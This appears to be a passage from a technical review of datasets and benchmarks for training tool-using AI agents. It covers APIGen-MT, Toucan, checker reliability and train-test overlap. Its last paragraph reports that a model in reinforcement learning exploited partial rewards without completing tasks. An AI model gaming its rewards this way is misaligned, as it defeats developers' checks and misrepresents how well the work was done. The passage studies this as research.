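Benchmarks also tend to leave out services that are hard to access. In 2025, Mo and colleagues noted that most MCP benchmarks covered only around ten servers. Servers that need a login are especially hard to include because each research team has to create accounts, pay for some of them and keep the passwords out of the published files. Toucan excludes such servers. The servers that remain often provide public information such as weather, maps and share prices.

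Tasks that change real accounts are rarer still. A test on a live service could buy real plane tickets or send messages to strangers, so benchmarks on these services mostly consist of lookup tasks. Most of DynamicMCPBench's tasks, for example, only read data. An agent could do very well on such tasks and still be careless with payments or deletions, where a mistake can do the user much more harm. Researchers can test some of these actions safely in containers, but only with software they can install themselves. Developers still have to write imitations of a bank's or an airline's systems.

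## APIGen-MT and Toucan, training sets built from the same parts

A trajectory is worth imitating only if the agent did the task correctly, so building a training set requires the same kinds of checker as building a benchmark.

Wrong verdicts affect training sets differently from benchmarks, though. A false fail distorts a benchmark's score, but it removes only one example from a training set, and the makers can generate more. A false pass does more harm in training because the model will imitate the mistake, and a checker that always misses the same error can let through enough examples for the model to learn to make it regularly.

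Discarding failed runs also raises the share of easy tasks in the data, because agents fail hard tasks more often. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, examined 34,772 trajectories that had passed their checks. In 40.9% of them, the agent made at most two decisions that a model could learn from, and only 10.0% contained a good decision after a genuine error.

Every APIGen-MT task has an answer key, but the tasks all take place in τ-bench's two simulated businesses. Toucan's tasks use tools on real MCP servers but have no answer keys.

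### APIGen-MT starts from the answer

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably write a long conversation in one go, because a single invented detail in the middle can spoil the rest. They therefore produce a "blueprint" first, which consists of a request, calls and required facts, like a τ-bench task. The process has six steps:

1. They draw a graph of τ-bench's 28 tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second can use the first one's output and the policy allows the pair. In the keyboard exchange, for example, an arrow would lead from the tool that opens an order to the one that lists a product's versions.
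2. A random walk along the arrows picks a plausible combination of tools. A language model gets this combination along with some policy rules, database records, a persona and a few example tasks, and writes a blueprint.
3. A program checks the format and runs the calls in τ-bench. It then applies the policy rules, rewritten as Python unit tests, to find calls that conflict, such as returning an order and then cancelling it.
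4. A committee of language models compares the request with the changes the calls made to the database. Each model gives a 0 or 1 for correctness, completeness, creativity and whether the outputs answer the customer's questions, and the majority decides.
5. If the blueprint fails, a model summarises the reasons and the first model revises it, up to three times for the shop and five times for the airline.
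6. GPT-4o plays the agent in a conversation with a simulated customer, who reveals the request bit by bit. The trajectory enters the dataset only if the final database and the agent's messages match the ground truth, as in τ-bench's reward. Each task gets up to three attempts.

To make longer tasks, Prabhakar and colleagues combine several accepted blueprints that share a persona. They rerun the policy tests on the combined calls, have a model write a single request that covers them all, and send the result back to the committee.

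With the feedback loop, 70% of blueprints passed, compared with 28% without it. The conversations had a success rate of 67%. If both figures are shares of tasks, about 47 of every 100 proposed tasks produced a usable trajectory. The trajectories average seven tool calls and six customer messages.

The feedback loop probably also lets through some bad blueprints. If a faulty blueprint has a 10% chance of passing each committee review and the revisions never fix the fault, its chance of passing by the end of the third revision's review is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The reviewing models may also miss the same kinds of errors as the writing model, because the team used GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 for both roles.

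The simulated conversation catches some of these errors. If the request and the annotated calls don't match, an agent that follows the request will leave the database in a different state than the calls would, and the trajectory won't enter the dataset. An error survives only if GPT-4o makes the same mistake as the blueprint. This is a much better safeguard than the committee alone, but nobody has measured how well it works. Prabhakar and colleagues don't report a human review of the finished data, whereas for API-Bank and ToolAlpaca, people checked 100 examples from each.

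The final check has the same gaps as τ-bench's. The unit tests cover the planned calls but not the conversation, so an agent that exchanges an item without asking the user to confirm can still produce an accepted trajectory. A model trained on enough of these trajectories could learn to skip the confirmation, and τ-bench wouldn't penalise it.

#### Results of the trained models

Prabhakar and colleagues trained the xLAM-2 models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters. The largest scored 56.2% on τ-bench, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and 52.9% for GPT-4o. It also ranked first on BFCL v3 in April 2025, with 78.2%. Most of its lead came from multi-turn tasks, where it scored 75.1% and GPT-4o scored 41.0%. It scored lower than GPT-4o on BFCL's live single-turn questions, with 72.6% against 79.7%.

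These results can't all be credited to APIGen-MT, because the team also trained the models on the older APIGen data and on trajectories from other domains. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, where they trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 released trajectories alone. Its average on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks rose from 23.8% to 35.7%. That is a substantial gain, but the model still scored well below xLAM-2-8B, which reached 44.7% from a different starting model.

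### Toucan starts from real servers

Xu and colleagues collected roughly 2,800 MCP servers, of which 871 could be used remotely and without credentials. They then used test questions to screen out servers with faulty tools, leaving 495 servers that offer more than 2,000 tools.

Five open models wrote tasks for these servers. Each task was meant to need one to three tools, and some tasks combine several servers. Kimi-K2, one of the five models, then rated every task from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as realism and how hard it is to choose the right tools. Three models, in two agent frameworks, attempted the tasks on the real servers. A program then discarded runs with no tool calls or with failed tool responses, and GPT-OSS-120B rated the rest for completeness and conciseness.

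One of Kimi-K2's six ratings, "verifiable", estimates how easily someone could check the answer, from 1 (checking would take extensive human judgment) to 5 (simple rules or an exact match would be enough). Nobody wrote down the correct answer, though. The tool responses are real, but a model's opinion is the only evidence that the agent used them correctly. GPT-OSS-120B also produced some of the trajectories it judged, and judges of whole trajectories tend to accept false claims of success.

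Some of the 1.5 million trajectories are weak, as a sample record in the paper shows. The user wants to see a policy document's structure, change every "Q3 2024" to "Q1 2025" and add footnotes to the last three sections. The task got a 4 for verifiability, but the agent used only one of the three intended tools. The judge gave the trajectory a 2 for completeness, meaning that key requirements were missing and the user couldn't directly use the result. The dataset still includes the trajectory, with its ratings attached.

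For their own training, Xu and colleagues used a stricter selection of 119,300 examples, about 8% of the total. The tasks needed a 5 for quality and realism, the trajectories needed at least a 4 for completeness and conciseness, and the agent had to use all the intended tools. They didn't select on the "verifiable" rating. About a third of the selected examples come from an extension in which none of the available tools fits the request and the agent makes no call.

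Discarding failed tool responses also removes some of the benefit of training on real servers, because a model that never sees errors or timeouts can't learn to recover from them. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes the opposite approach, keeping trajectories with errors if the final result is right. An answer key makes this easier because a program can use it to check whether the agent recovered.

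#### Gains and losses after training

Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5. These are the scores before and after training, in percent:

| Test | 7B | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL v3, overall | 55.1 → 58.3 | 57.7 → 65.1 | 61.7 → 70.5 |
| BFCL v3, non-live single-turn calls | 84.2 → 78.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 85.6 → 87.1 |
| BFCL v3, multi-turn | 12.9 → 22.6 | 19.8 → 35.3 | 26.4 → 46.5 |
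| τ-bench, average | 15.0 → 22.5 | 30.9 → 35.2 | 38.8 → 42.3 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 16.7 → 10.5 | 20.2 → 20.2 | 21.1 → 20.2 |

Overall scores rose for every model size, mainly because of gains on multi-turn tasks, and the 32B model scored 0.1 points higher overall than GPT-4.5 Preview. But the 7B model lost almost 6 points on non-live single-turn calls, the easiest part of BFCL, and no model improved on telecom.

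The team also trained the 14B model on the data in stages. With only the basic single-turn trajectories, its score on τ-bench's retail tasks fell from 44.5% to 37.0%, and its score on recognising BFCL questions that no tool could answer fell from 68.5% to 46.9%. The second drop was presumably because every example had taught it to make a call, and adding the examples without calls raised that score to 77.9%. The retail score passed its starting level only when the team added multi-turn conversations, which brought it to 48.5%, so real tool responses alone were not enough to make the model a better customer-service agent.

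### The two datasets compared

A direct comparison is possible because xLAM-2-32B apparently started from Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models that Xu and colleagues trained. The scores in this table, in percent, come from their paper and from Prabhakar and colleagues', except for xLAM-2's telecom score, which comes from *Towards General Agentic Intelligence*:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | After training on Toucan | xLAM-2-32B |
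| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL v3, overall | 61.7 | 70.5 | 75.8 |
| BFCL v3, multi-turn | 26.4 | 46.5 | 66.4 |
| BFCL v3, live single-turn calls | 76.0 | 78.9 | 73.8 |
| τ-bench, retail | 51.5 | 55.7 | 64.3 |
| τ-bench, airline | 26.0 | 29.0 | 45.0 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 21.1 | 20.2 | 16.7 |

xLAM-2 was clearly better on τ-bench and on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, although APIGen-MT has only 5,000 trajectories. The Toucan model was better on live single-turn questions, which involve a wide variety of tools. Neither improved on telecom, whose tools appear in neither training set.

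The teams tested their models separately, and the size of xLAM-2's gain depends heavily on which baseline is used. Prabhakar and colleagues report 24.4% for the untrained Qwen2.5-32B on τ-bench retail, while Xu and colleagues measured 51.5%. xLAM-2 gains 40 points over the first baseline and 13 over the second. Li and colleagues measured 48.7% for the same untrained model on τ²-bench's retail tasks, so the higher baseline is probably closer to what the model can do.

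### What a gain on τ-bench shows

APIGen-MT's trajectories use τ-bench's tools and policies, and apparently also its customers and orders. About 3,500 of them are in the retail domain, which has 500 customers. If the conversations are spread evenly, the model is trained on about seven with each customer before it is tested.

This would be reasonable for a company that wants an agent for its own shop, since it would train the agent on its own tools and rules. The high score then shows that the method works when the training matches the job, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has become better at using tools in general. The model may also have learned the refund rules from examples and no longer need to read the policy. Researchers could test this by changing a few rules and checking whether the model follows the new version.

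It is also unclear how well the training tasks were kept apart from the test tasks. Prabhakar and colleagues don't describe comparing their generated tasks with τ-bench's 165 test tasks or explain where the example tasks in the second step came from. Random sampling should make most of the generated tasks different from the test tasks, but some could be near-duplicates because the airline domain has only six tools that change the database. Comparing the annotated calls in the two sets would find most of these duplicates.

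Hu and colleagues are more open about this. They label their results on τ-bench's airline tasks a "seen-task" setting, meaning the test tasks were also used in training. Their τ²-bench scores are consistent with a test set of 40 retail, 20 airline and 40 telecom tasks. That is smaller than the full benchmark, as expected if they had reserved the rest for training.

Even when the training and test tasks are different, sharing an environment can have a very large effect on scores. After training, Hu and colleagues' version of Qwen3-8B scored 95% on telecom, up from 20%. They compare it with a model from *EnvFactory* (2026), which trained in environments built by another model. The two are almost equal on BFCL, at 78.6% and 77.6%, but on τ²-bench they scored 74.2% and 26.7%. Hu and colleagues conclude that skill at function calling doesn't carry over to tasks where the state changes. Their model's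 familiarity with τ²-bench's tools and rules is another likely reason for the gap, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Testing models on new tasks in the same environment can show whether their high scores hold beyond the original tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes an automatic method for adding tasks to τ²-bench that cover more combinations of tools. Models with near-maximum scores on the original tasks did worse on the new ones. However, the new tasks are deliberately harder, so the drop isn't evidence that the models had memorised the old ones.

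### Results on unrelated benchmarks

A benchmark that shares no tools with the training data is a better test of general skill. On the tool-calling benchmark ACEBench, *Towards General Agentic Intelligence* reports overall scores of 34.8%, 52.5% and 36.5% for the 8B, 32B and 70B versions of xLAM-2. Qwen3-8B scored 65.9% without extra training, although xLAM-2-8B beats it by 10 to 13 points on τ-bench. These models have different starting points, so the gap doesn't prove that training made xLAM-2 worse. But *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) also reports a lower tool-calling score for xLAM-2-8B than for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is probably the model it was trained from.

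There is clearer evidence of harm from a model called Simia. Li and colleagues used APIGen-MT's 5,000 trajectories as examples, from which GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote 90,000 new ones, inventing the tool responses as they went. Qwen3-8B then trained on these. Its average on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks rose to 49.3%, more than it gained from the 5,000 checked trajectories. When Hu and colleagues tested it on BFCL, however, it did far worse than the untrained model:

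| Part of BFCL | Qwen3-8B | Simia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple calls | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Parallel calls | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-turn, base group | 36.0% | 1.0% |
| Overall, as Hu and colleagues calculate it | 67.3% | 43.1% |

The τ-bench shop allows only one call at a time, so the model may have learned never to make several at once. The fall in the multi-turn score is harder to explain and could partly be a formatting problem. Training on invented tool responses can't be the whole cause, because a Simia model trained on similar data for other benchmarks kept an overall score of 64.4%. The narrow focus on τ-bench's two businesses probably lowered the scores more. xLAM-2 avoided this problem on BFCL, perhaps because its training also included varied single-turn calls.

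Toucan has less overlap with the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used. It leaves out most of MCP-Universe's servers because they need special configuration, but models trained on Toucan still did better on that benchmark than models of the same size without that training. The 32B version outperformed much larger open models on 3D design. These results are better evidence of general improvement than a gain on τ-bench would be for a model trained with τ-bench's tools.

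### Newer sets with working tools and programmed checks

Several projects from 2026 try to combine APIGen-MT's answer keys with Toucan's variety of tools. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), the model trains on 20 MCP servers for areas such as finance, travel and shopping. The servers execute the calls, so a payment can fail because of a low balance or an expired coupon, and the harness can reset every server to a known state. In *EnvFactory*, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking designs, writes and tests the servers. The tools in both projects are working programs that follow the real protocol, but that doesn't mean anyone uses them outside training.

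*ASTRA* (2026) starts from the tool descriptions of 1,585 MCP servers and mixes real tools with simulated ones. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) creates variants of tasks that already have a reliable answer. It makes the request vaguer, adds distractor tools or disturbs the tool responses, but only in ways that leave the answer key valid. This addresses a weakness of real tools, which tend to cover a narrow area and fail in only a few ways.

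Hu and colleagues check individual decisions as well as the final result. If an agent used an order number that it couldn't have known from the conversation, they don't train the model on that call, even if the run succeeded. In their test with Qwen3-8B, this raised the average over τ-bench, τ²-bench and BFCL from 65.2% to 68.0%. They trained each version only once, so the difference could be partly chance.

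It isn't yet clear how much training with working tools helps on real services. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that models trained with simulated tools can do well on τ²-bench but do poorly on MCPMark and BFCL v4, and attributes this to simulations that miss complex state changes. Its own 8B model did better than earlier models of this kind, scoring 61.8% on τ²-bench and 51.4% on BFCL v4, but it scored only 8.9% on MCPMark, which uses real software.

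#### A training set with a declared overlap

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI (2026) explain in unusual detail what their training shares with the tests. They built 430 office tasks on MCP servers, and each task has a Python program that checks the final state against several criteria. They dropped 27 tasks that relied on outside services with call limits or didn't run the same way every time, leaving 363 for training and 40 for testing.

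The model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first imitated 3,000 trajectories that scored above 0.9 and then trained by reinforcement learning. These are its scores before and after, in percent:

| Test | Before | After | Overlap with the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 40 reserved tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | same kinds of task and environment |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | some servers and tool schemas |
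| τ²-bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | some similar skills and possibly tools |
| BFCL v4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | some similar skills and possibly tools |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 20.5 | 26.3 | no software-engineering tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 44.9 | 47.7 | terminal use, but no software-engineering tasks |

The gains are largest where the overlap is greatest, but smaller gains appear elsewhere. This suggests that the model learned some general habits along with the details of its environment. In the programming tasks, for example, it ran a formal test in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%. These results come from a single training run, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

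*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports similar results for a model trained on customer support tasks at one simulated company. The model gained 7.4 points on τ²-bench's retail tasks, which resemble its training tasks, and 6.8 points on Toolathlon, which resembles them much less. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) also reports gains in software engineering, research and general tool use with one training system, but its models were trained separately for each area.

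Checker errors are more serious in reinforcement learning, because the model can discover and exploit them. In an early version of their training, Mehta and colleagues rewarded parts of a run, and the model learned to collect those rewards without finishing the task. They then switched to a single reward for the whole run, based on the share of criteria met. Runs that met fewer than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for effort, such as making six calls, using several different tools and ending normally. A run that met no criteria could therefore earn as much as one that met four of ten. The effort reward gave the model something to learn from when it rarely completed a task, but it also rewarded activity whether or not it helped. The published scores don't have this problem, because each benchmark used its own checker.
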